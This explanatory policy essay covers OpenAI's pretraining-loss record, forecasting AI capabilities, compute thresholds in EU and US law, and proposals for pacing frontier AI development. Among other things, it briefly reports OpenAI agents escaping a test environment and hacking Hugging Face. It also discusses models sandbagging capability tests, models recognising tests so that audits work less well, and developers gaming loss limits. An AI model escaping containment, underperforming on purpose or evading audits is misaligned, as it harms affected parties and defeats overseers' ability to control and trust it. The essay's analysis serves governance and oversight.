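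On this account, OpenAI also had more compute than its earlier runs could use, so it could quickly enlarge the next few models. gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five to six months, and outside estimates give three to four months for a very large training run, so the schedule is feasible. gw did not claim that this is definitely what happened, but called it the explanation that others must improve on and criticized METR for leaving it out.

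The size of the drop is roughly consistent with a catch-up. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of about 0.91. If OpenAI reached 0.76 in the late summer of 2026, as gw's dates imply, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year. That is twice METR's early rate and about a quarter of the later one. A company improving steadily at 0.04 a year would have reached the same loss. That is still faster than a fixed recipe with diminishing returns would have improved, so some progress in methods or data remains to be explained.

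Anthropic's record is a partial check because it comes from a different company and different test data. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. gw's explanation predicts a smaller speedup at the company that had not stalled. But if Anthropic's speedup is real, a delay at OpenAI cannot be the full explanation.

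The next few models should help distinguish the two explanations. If OpenAI was catching up, its progress should slow once it has applied the stored improvements and used the spare compute. If AI is making research faster, the pace should hold or increase.

### Could the break be an error of measurement?

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for it. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the whole text equally well.

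If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 with the old one, and OpenAI's progress before 2026 would have been faster than the chart suggests. The early slope would rise from 0.022 to roughly 0.035 a year, and the ratio of the later slope to the early one would fall from seven to about four and a half. The break would be smaller, but a tokenizer change in 2024 could not by itself have caused a steep drop in 2026.

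The philosopher Toby Ord worried more generally that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, and noted that OpenAI admits its set of unseen code is small. A small sample is less of a problem here than in an opinion poll because every model is tested on the same text, so any unusually hard code raises the loss of all 13 models.

The sample would mislead more seriously if it suited newer models better than older ones, for example because OpenAI had increased the share of code in its training text. Raschka mentions the share of code as an unglamorous choice that can still bring gains. OpenAI could test this by publishing the same models' losses on ordinary prose.

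Anthropic's data makes it less likely that the improvement is purely an artefact, since a flaw in OpenAI's test set would not affect Anthropic's losses. On present evidence, OpenAI's pretraining did improve much faster in 2026, though the exact multiple deserves little weight. The best-supported cause is the delay that gw describes.

### Why don't the capability indices show a break?

If a lower loss makes a model more capable, a sharp fall in loss should produce a sharp rise in test scores. METR looked for such a rise in Epoch AI's index and in its own, the MCI, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Neither index shows a change of trend when the loss fell.

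In a December 5, 2026 note described by Techkoll, three METR researchers offered their hypothesis about long answers as a possible explanation. Both indices let a model write as much as is useful, so it can gain points either by predicting text better or by using a long answer better. The researchers think the balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time.

In an invented example, an index rises by 14 points every year. In 2025, better pretraining adds 2 points and better use of long answers adds 12. In 2026, they add 10 and 4. The index still rises in a straight line, which could hide the sharp change in both causes.

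According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote in an essay that written reasoning does not reduce a model's loss, so a developer could make great progress in reasoning that does not show in the loss record, as OpenAI did with o1 and o3.

The hypothesis has a weakness, which is that gains from longer answers would have had to slow, by coincidence, at about the time pretraining sped up. METR or Epoch AI could test the hypothesis by having models released at different times answer without written reasoning. If it is right, the trend in their scores should change in early 2026.

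The trends might also differ for simpler reasons. Epoch AI's frontier trend follows the best model from any company, and nostalgebraist pointed out that Anthropic had by then overtaken OpenAI. A sudden improvement at the second-place company could leave the trend unchanged. Nobody knows how many index points a given fall in loss should correspond to, so a straight line on one scale may be a curve on the other.

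### Putting a date on an ability

Forecasters who want to predict when models will reach a given capability usually extend a trend in test scores. Epoch AI partly tested this method in its study of whether progress had accelerated. It compared curves ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and judged them mainly by how well they predicted the next six months. On each of the three measures where progress had sped up, several accelerating curves predicted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. Curves with similar six-month predictions can differ by years on when scores will reach a distant level.

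The choice of models also affects the forecast. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's capability index with different subsets of models. METR's recent trend is 29 points a year, but dprkay found that a single jump with the first of the larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fit the data quite well. A forecaster who fits a jump will predict a smaller gain over the next year than one who fits only a steeper line.

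METR's measure of task length is easier to interpret, because it gives the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks a model can usually complete. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it to allow for uncertainty about how long people really take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The task lengths were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the measure doubles every four months, that error would shift the date when models reach a given task length by about five months. This is tolerable for a forecast of several years, provided the doubling time doesn't change, as it did in 2024.

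OpenAI's loss record gives a similar range of dates. Pachocki singled out a range of losses whose upper edge is 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the pace since February 2026 and almost three years at the earlier pace. A forecaster in January 2026 had no data for calculating the faster pace. Pachocki named no specific abilities, so even an exact date for reaching 0.70 would not show what a model at that loss could do.

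A developer that keeps its training recipe fixed can forecast its next model's loss from runs that use a small fraction of the compute, and it can often forecast average scores on familiar tests. Nobody can forecast as reliably when a model will first be able to do a particular task. That date depends partly on methods not yet invented, how well post-training works, and how much computation users will pay for per answer.

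## What do laws based on training compute catch and miss?

A law about powerful AI models has to define them, but nobody can reliably forecast a model's capabilities before it exists. Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly relied on training compute, which a developer can estimate before a run begins. They set a threshold, and any model trained with more operations than that is subject to legal duties. The threshold covers the right models only to the extent that compute predicts capability, and better methods and post-training have made compute a less reliable predictor.

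### The lines now in law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), Article 3 defines this risk in terms of capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to decide whether a model that generates text, images or video is general-purpose.

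A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the upper compute threshold. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

A developer whose model crosses the line can contest the presumption by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should weigh, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the model's benchmark results and the number of users. Parameters and data therefore appear in the law only as evidence for a decision about a particular model.

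California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and according to the National Law Review, it took effect on January 1, 2026, with some provisions following in 2027. The strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model above the threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators had narrowed the bill to meet objections by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and excluding models below the compute threshold.

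New York's RAISE Act, in the amended form signed on March 27, 2026, has the same compute threshold and revenue test. Illinois has also enacted a law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The 10²⁶ threshold predates these state laws. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more compute than that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states still use the number.

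### Why lawmakers count operations

Training compute rises with both active parameters and training tokens, so a compute line covers both halves of the popular claim about scale. A line based on either half alone would sort models badly. Meta trained Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens each, so a token limit would treat them as equals. A limit of 500 billion parameters would catch DeepSeek-V3 and miss Llama 3.1 405B, which took more than eleven times as much compute. (In this case the parameter limit would happen to catch the stronger model.)

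A parameter limit would also be easy to avoid. Developers already train smaller models on more text because they are cheaper to run, and a limit would give them another reason to do so. Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is harder to avoid because, for a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model.

Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip released in 2020, performs at most about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in twelve weeks would take about 44,000 of these chips at full speed, and more in practice because chips never sustain that speed for long. Even with newer chips, a developer has to buy or rent thousands. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning how the customer designed its model.

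In choosing whether to regulate by compute or by capability, what matters most is when each can be measured. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least a year. That definition is closer to what lawmakers care about, but nobody can apply it until the model is finished and tested. By then, the developer may already be using the model internally, or someone may have stolen it.

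### A first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. They propose using it as a first filter, to alert regulators to upcoming models and require developers to study the risks of those models. Safeguards should then depend on tests of the finished model. If a regulator requires precautions because of compute alone, a developer should be able to drop them once tests show they are unnecessary.

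A compute threshold also keeps the law's burden small. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, calls such thresholds the best available tool for limiting the burden of regulation. Without one, a legislature would have to cover every developer or find another way to exempt most of them. Training compute also tracks what a developer spent, so a high threshold tends to leave out companies that cannot afford a compliance department.

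In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, by contrast, Hooker (2024) doubted that a model's risk changes at any particular amount of compute, or that researchers can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker concluded that thresholds in their current form were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds, since existing rules mostly use them to trigger scrutiny and leave the choice of safeguards for later. This is a good answer for weak models that cross a threshold, because their developers have to do some testing and paperwork, and the tests can show that nothing more is needed. The reply is much less convincing for a dangerous model that stays below the threshold, since nobody has to test it and no later step corrects the mistake. Heim and Koessler accept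 that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and expect other laws to deal with part of the problem.

California's legislators made a similar concession in SB 53. One of the law's findings, reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which includes a compute threshold, a year after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047. In explaining that 2024 veto, he questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks.

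A compute threshold determines only which models and developers a law covers, and a law can miss an incident for other reasons. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the incident too minor to require reporting under SB 53. A lower compute threshold would not have made the incident reportable.

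### What counts as training

One developer can be above a compute threshold and another below it, even if both use the same amount of compute, when one law counts more kinds of work than another. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU total is broader because Recital 111 of the AI Act also includes compute used to generate synthetic training data.

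Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pretraining compute. Published scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, and many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so counting fine-tuning would mean measuring compute again each time. Fine-tuning also used little compute, usually about 1% of the amount used in pretraining and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from a small robotics model.

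Reinforcement learning has since made that last argument outdated, so the laws have held up better than the advice on this point. By mid-2025, at least one developer seems to have used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU line, but counting only pretraining would put the model well below it.

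Even the broader count leaves out two important sources of capability: the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation and the extra compute users use for longer answers. A user can raise a model's token limit without changing its training total.

### How fast a fixed line ages

Because of algorithmic progress, the kind of model that a fixed line was meant to catch gradually slips under it. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, the number of months until a tenth of the compute is enough is:

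Months = 12 × ln(10) / ln(g)

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a sixfold gain per year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes ln(10)/ln(6) = 2.30/1.79 years, or about 15 months. The table also gives results for a threefold yearly gain and for a twelvefold one, which is possible if outsiders have overestimated recent models' compute. The last column starts from September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, and ends in early December 2026.

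| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough | Compute now needed for what took 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 12-fold | 11 months | 5 × 10²⁴ |

If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a developer could now match the capability of a model that just reached California's compute threshold when the law was signed, using little more compute than the EU's threshold. This assumes the developer knows the best current methods. Companies keep many of those methods secret, so a newcomer would usually need more compute. The efficiency gain also varies with the size of the training run.

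The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP provides a real example of the same process. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. GPT-4 was released in March 2023 and is the earliest model on Epoch's list of those above the threshold. To match it while staying below the threshold, a developer needed to cut training compute by slightly more than half. That would take five months if training efficiency improved sixfold a year, or eight months if it improved threefold.

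A rule based only on training compute can cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, beat Llama 3.1 405B in DeepSeek's own tests of mathematics and exam questions. Its training took a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while Llama's took almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but R1 would have crossed the threshold only if its extra training had taken twice as much compute as V3's pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training exceeded the threshold.

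Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. The record of OpenAI's pretraining loss makes this less certain. If the rate of improvement can change several-fold within a year, a regulator that planned around the old rate will adjust too late. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold. California's Department of Technology must review developments every year, but even if the review were prompt, the state's threshold would already be out of date by a factor of six.

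Whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on the danger it is meant to address. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as giving useful help to someone building a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as models need less compute to gain that ability. If the danger comes from abilities so new that nobody has learned to defend against them, the threshold should stay near the frontier and may need to rise. A single threshold can't serve both aims for long. Heim and Koessler list other reasons to raise a threshold, including evidence that models above it are fairly harmless and the growing number of small developers it covers.

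### How many models cross the lines

Some capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold, but growing budgets and cheaper chips push many others over it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers according to Rijo. Hardly any had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The first that Epoch AI recorded was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers would grow. They assumed that the compute used for AI would rise by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They also assumed that 40% of it would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

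| Line | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

In this forecast, the number of models above 10²⁶ grows about fortyfold, and the number above 10²⁵ grows five- to sixfold. California's threshold would cover more models at the end of 2028 than the EU's did in 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar result, with about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios for 2030 give 61 and 528, so even the rough size of the number is uncertain.

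The laws may cover more or fewer models than these forecasts include. Some of the included models will never be offered in Europe or America, and some generate only images or video and so may not qualify as general-purpose under the AI Act. On the other hand, companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own. Both forecasts also draw on a database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. The number of companies may matter more to a regulator than the number of models, because a developer with ten models can write one safety framework for all of them.

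Both forecasts assume that developers will keep using more compute in their largest runs. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP is a reason to doubt this. If other leading companies have also found that better methods improve models more than larger runs do, the number of models above the threshold will grow more slowly than forecast, while the models below it become more capable.

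Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a much steadier load for a regulator. But it would still miss capable models trained efficiently. If one company trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would move to 10²⁶, and a better model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would be exempt. A developer would also need to know its rivals' compute to know whether the law covered its own model.

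Outsiders cannot easily check which developers have exceeded a compute threshold. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, those estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, eleven have estimates between 1.0 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and eight have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models belong on the list. It estimated GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below California's threshold of 10²⁶, but the data that Mertens and colleagues used imply about 4 × 10²⁷, forty times the threshold.

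A regulator can demand the real figures, which Epoch AI cannot do. But it still needs a reason to ask a company that has not reported anything, and public estimates this uncertain are a weak reason. Records from cloud companies would help, though several of the largest developers own their chips.

### The dispute over a federal line

Congress has not set a national compute threshold, and in late 2026 the AI industry and its critics were arguing over where one should be. In October, news organizations reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill that would set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and place duties on large developers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously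 injuring more than 50 people.

The draft therefore sets a low threshold for oversight and a very high one for intervention. Heim and Koessler recommended a similar division, in which training compute determines who has to report and what happens next depends on evidence about the model.

David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to the bill almost at once. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes a post in which he asked whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier. Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but thought it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could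 Raise Costs* (2026) reports that leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Large companies could afford compliance more easily than small ones, so a rule aimed at the leaders might protect them from competition.

His worry about smaller companies has some basis. At the efficiency of DeepSeek-V3's training, 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 8.5 million chip-hours, or roughly $17 million at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. This excludes salaries, experiments and failed runs, but a well-funded startup could pay it, and the price will fall as chips improve. The forecast growth in the number of models above the threshold also supports his worry.

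Under a revenue test like California's, a startup that crossed 10²⁵ operations would not take on the heaviest duties until it earned $500 million a year. Sacks's argument is therefore strongest against a compute threshold with no revenue test, or with one set so low that a growing company would soon exceed it.

Sacks's premise about the frontier fits the evidence less well. Some leading models may well take 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 was already 4.6 × 10²⁶ in early 2025, and developers have since had almost two years to build larger clusters. But according to Anthropic's disclosure, some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with less than ten times the proposed threshold, and a few of its other models could be below it. Sacks is describing the largest training runs, which are no longer the only way to produce a leading model.

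According to the same disclosure, most of Anthropic's 2026 models do not meet the definition of a frontier model in the laws already in force in California and New York. Anthropic still has duties as a company if it has trained even one model above 10²⁶, but the rules for individual models would not apply to most of what it released that year. The EU's threshold is lower and probably covers more of them. It may also cover some models that Kaplan's figure would place below it, because the EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, while Kaplan's figure covers only the training run.

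Anthropic has commercial interests on both sides of this dispute. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover many of its models that a threshold of 10²⁶ would leave out. But Anthropic has published a safety policy since 2023 and already does much of what such laws require, so new duties would cost it less than they would cost a rival starting from nothing. Sacks's point about established companies holds even if his figure for the frontier is too high.

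Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has warned that a test based on compute alone would miss powerful models, a problem that affects his own company's threshold as well as higher ones. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ by about March 2028, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would keep covering such a model for about 15 months longer than the state laws would. Lowering the threshold again would restore coverage for a while, but each reduction brings in more small developers with ordinary models, which is what Sacks objects to. A revenue test protects those developers but also exempts any small company that builds a dangerous model.

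Lawmakers can reduce this conflict by adding a second way for a model to come under the law. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, to catch the strongest models, or with user numbers, to catch the most widely used ones. The Commission's power to designate models provides a second route, and could cover a model such as DeepSeek-V3 that stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP. Designation is slower than the compute-based presumption because officials first have to notice the model and make a case, and much of the evidence will exist only after release. California and New York have no equivalent route because they define a frontier model by compute.

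California may soon rely less on its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies and independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. The recommendations, which would need legislation, would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has released an updated FRONTIER Act. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would set a federal floor for AI legislation and add a category of catastrophic risk for AI systems that train their own successors. A model trained with much less than 10²⁶ FLOP could create that risk if it were good enough at research.

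## What measure could a limit on AI development use?

The compute thresholds now in law impose duties on developers that train large models, but they don't limit how capable the next model can be. Some people in the industry want limits on development itself. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" AI development. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has argued that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports that he wants voluntary slowdowns to become more common until the industry has shared safety requirements backed by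 outside auditors, governments or international organizations.

The choice of what to limit depends on what one thinks makes models capable. Someone who credits pretraining will want to limit how low pretraining loss can go, or, if they credit research, how much compute companies use for experiments.

### Pretraining loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record partly to support a proposal for "common limits". Developers would commit to staying within a level defined by pretraining loss and other measurements until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a concrete milestone (passage quoted in David Manheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). The industry could then agree on the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior.

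Pachocki has not proposed a value for the first limit, but he expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects models at that loss to recognize tests more often, and current auditing methods to work less well on them.

A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute because loss reflects every improvement in pretraining. A developer that finds better text or a better optimizer can build a stronger model with the same compute, but that model will have a lower loss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, prefers loss to compute alone for this reason. A limit on loss also doesn't require anyone to guess which abilities to test for. If Pachocki is right that surprising abilities come mainly from better compression, the limit would cover abilities nobody has thought of. Developers can forecast the loss before a training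 run and monitor it during the run, so they can stop before the model is finished.

An auditor could measure loss by running the pretrained model on text that the developer had never seen. Each company now uses its own text, so one number cannot yet serve as a limit for two companies. Manheim also pointed out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which alone lowers Anthropic's loss per token. If two models assign the same probability to the same passage, the one whose tokenizer splits it into more tokens has a lower loss per token.

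| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Total loss on the passage | 800 | 800 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.64 |

With a limit of 0.70 per token, company B would have to stop and company A could carry on, although their models are equally good at predicting the passage. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a simple correction, which spreads each model's total loss over the same number of tokens:

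Adjusted loss = loss per token × own token count / reference token count

For company B, with company A's tokenizer as the reference, that gives 0.64 × 1,250 / 1,000 = 0.80. Several OpenAI employees told people on Manheim's side that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, but Manheim's complaint was that a company proposing a common rule should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting. The correction also doesn't account for differences in the test text, so the companies would still need to agree on which text to use.

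凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan welcomed the proposal but had three objections. One is that loss doesn't capture the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks developers could manipulate the measure with very little effort, by changing training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. Developers normally want to do well on a test, but a limit would give them a reason to do badly. For example, if the test text were mostly code, a developer could hold back some of its code until post-training. A trick that added 0.02 to OpenAI's measured loss would hide about a month and a half of progress at the pace since February 2026, or eleven months at the earlier pace. The commentator Zach Stein-Perlman made the same objection in a reply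 to Manheim. Manheim granted that developers could easily sabotage their results on a known text, but thought most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which consist of tasks for a model to practice and programs that grade its work. The company says it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

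Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own preferred rules, but the objection about reinforcement learning is sound. It applies only to using loss alone, though, and Pachocki's proposal mentions other measurements. If developers had to stop at a loss limit or a capability limit, whichever came first, they could not avoid the limits by moving effort into reinforcement learning, and a faked loss would matter less.

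### Capability scores and tests

Besides loss, Kaplan wants developers to track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit based on capability would hold back a model that reached a certain level, unless safeguards had improved to match. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors blocking the training or deployment of such models.

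Tested capability is the measure closest to what people who want limits are worried about. A capability test can detect an ability whether it came from more parameters, better text, reinforcement learning or a larger teacher model.

A limit on capability would be difficult to test for, because testing can begin only once a model is at least partly trained, and the result depends on how much computation the tester allows. If the limit were set at tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours, the best models in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests would have been under it with the smaller token budget and over it with the larger one. The measurements are also getting worse at the top of the range, where a limit would apply. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

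A developer could also train a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on AI research tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and by having automated auditors search the company's research for signs of sandbagging. It also suggests keeping some benchmarks private. These measures require outsiders to test internal models, and the government to have staff who can judge the results.

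Even an accurate test doesn't measure the research a company does while it waits, which is Stein-Perlman's main objection to limits on finished models. If methods improved sixfold a year and a company held back for two years, it could then train a model that would have taken 36 times as much compute before the pause. Capability would jump suddenly when the pause ended, and a rival that stole the methods could make the jump sooner. AI Futures Project would therefore use capability scores mainly to check whether limits on something else are working and whether they need tightening.

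### Compute spent on research

If capability comes mostly from finding better methods, a limit should slow the search for them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. Companies would use the rest for serving customers, for safeguards and for other research.

The company would log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours used, the person or program that started it, and the code, data or model involved. It would convert different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into categories. Anything that helps capability would count as capability research, even if it also helps safety. This category would include training runs, experiments, data preparation and the company's own use of models for this work.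 The company would publish each category's share of the computing, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as something other than capability research. An outside auditor would check the figures.

In Dean and Larsen's example of a company without limits, capability work uses 66% of compute, including 2% that serves customers but also produces training material. In their example with pacing, capability work uses 20% and serving customers uses 51%.

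The effect of such a cut depends on how much research needs compute. Under Tadepalli's formula, cutting the share from 66% to 20% would slow progress in methods by about 42% if research labor stayed the same. The real reduction could be larger, because part of that labor now comes from AI systems that run on the same chips.

A fixed share also works only for a limited time if the company keeps adding chips. If its total compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate Kumar and Manning assumed for AI as a whole, 20% of its compute after ten months would equal 66% of its compute at the start. To last longer, the limit would have to keep shrinking or apply to the amount of compute instead of the share.

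Dean and Larsen worry most about research run on outside computers that never enters the log, and about capability research that a company labels as something else. They concede that their basic method could not verify a slowdown if companies were determined to cheat, but think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 20% allowance could be using 26%, and one with a 5% allowance could be using 11%, more than double its limit.

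To avoid some of the sorting, AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, including the code, which leaves at most 5% for capability work. A company could still slip capability research into the published share, but it would pay the full cost and its competitors would get the results. Researchers might also avoid using the company's best methods in safety experiments because they would have to reveal them. The experiments would then be less relevant to the company's best models. The group would start with a published share of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

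Serving customers can also make models more capable. A company might sell access to another firm, have that firm generate training text or run reinforcement learning exercises, and then buy the results. AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. It accepts that people would keep finding cheaper ways to run models even if companies had to use all their compute for customers. This would matter because a model that is cheaper to run can write longer answers for the same money.

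I would be wrong to treat these gaps as fatal.

Pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic text generation and experiments all use compute, so a limit on research compute restricts them all while letting companies keep earning money. The percentage of compute used for research also reveals little about a company's methods. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence because it could help other developers, but compute shares should be easier to publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute.

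### Waiting periods for new models

A rule could also restrict which models are used in research, to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei prefers an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, for models with significantly greater capabilities.

Lifland, who works at AI Futures Project, used the group's forecasting model to estimate how much different limits would slow AI progress. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day period. If it kept this up throughout, the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work. Postponing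 one pretraining run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates this delay.

These are medians from wide ranges, and they depend on the model's assumption that AI-assisted research drives progress. Someone who thinks that large training runs drive it would expect a six-week postponement to delay progress by much closer to six weeks. The waiting period appeals to people who doubt that AI will speed up research very much, because if they are right, the rule will be only a small burden on companies.

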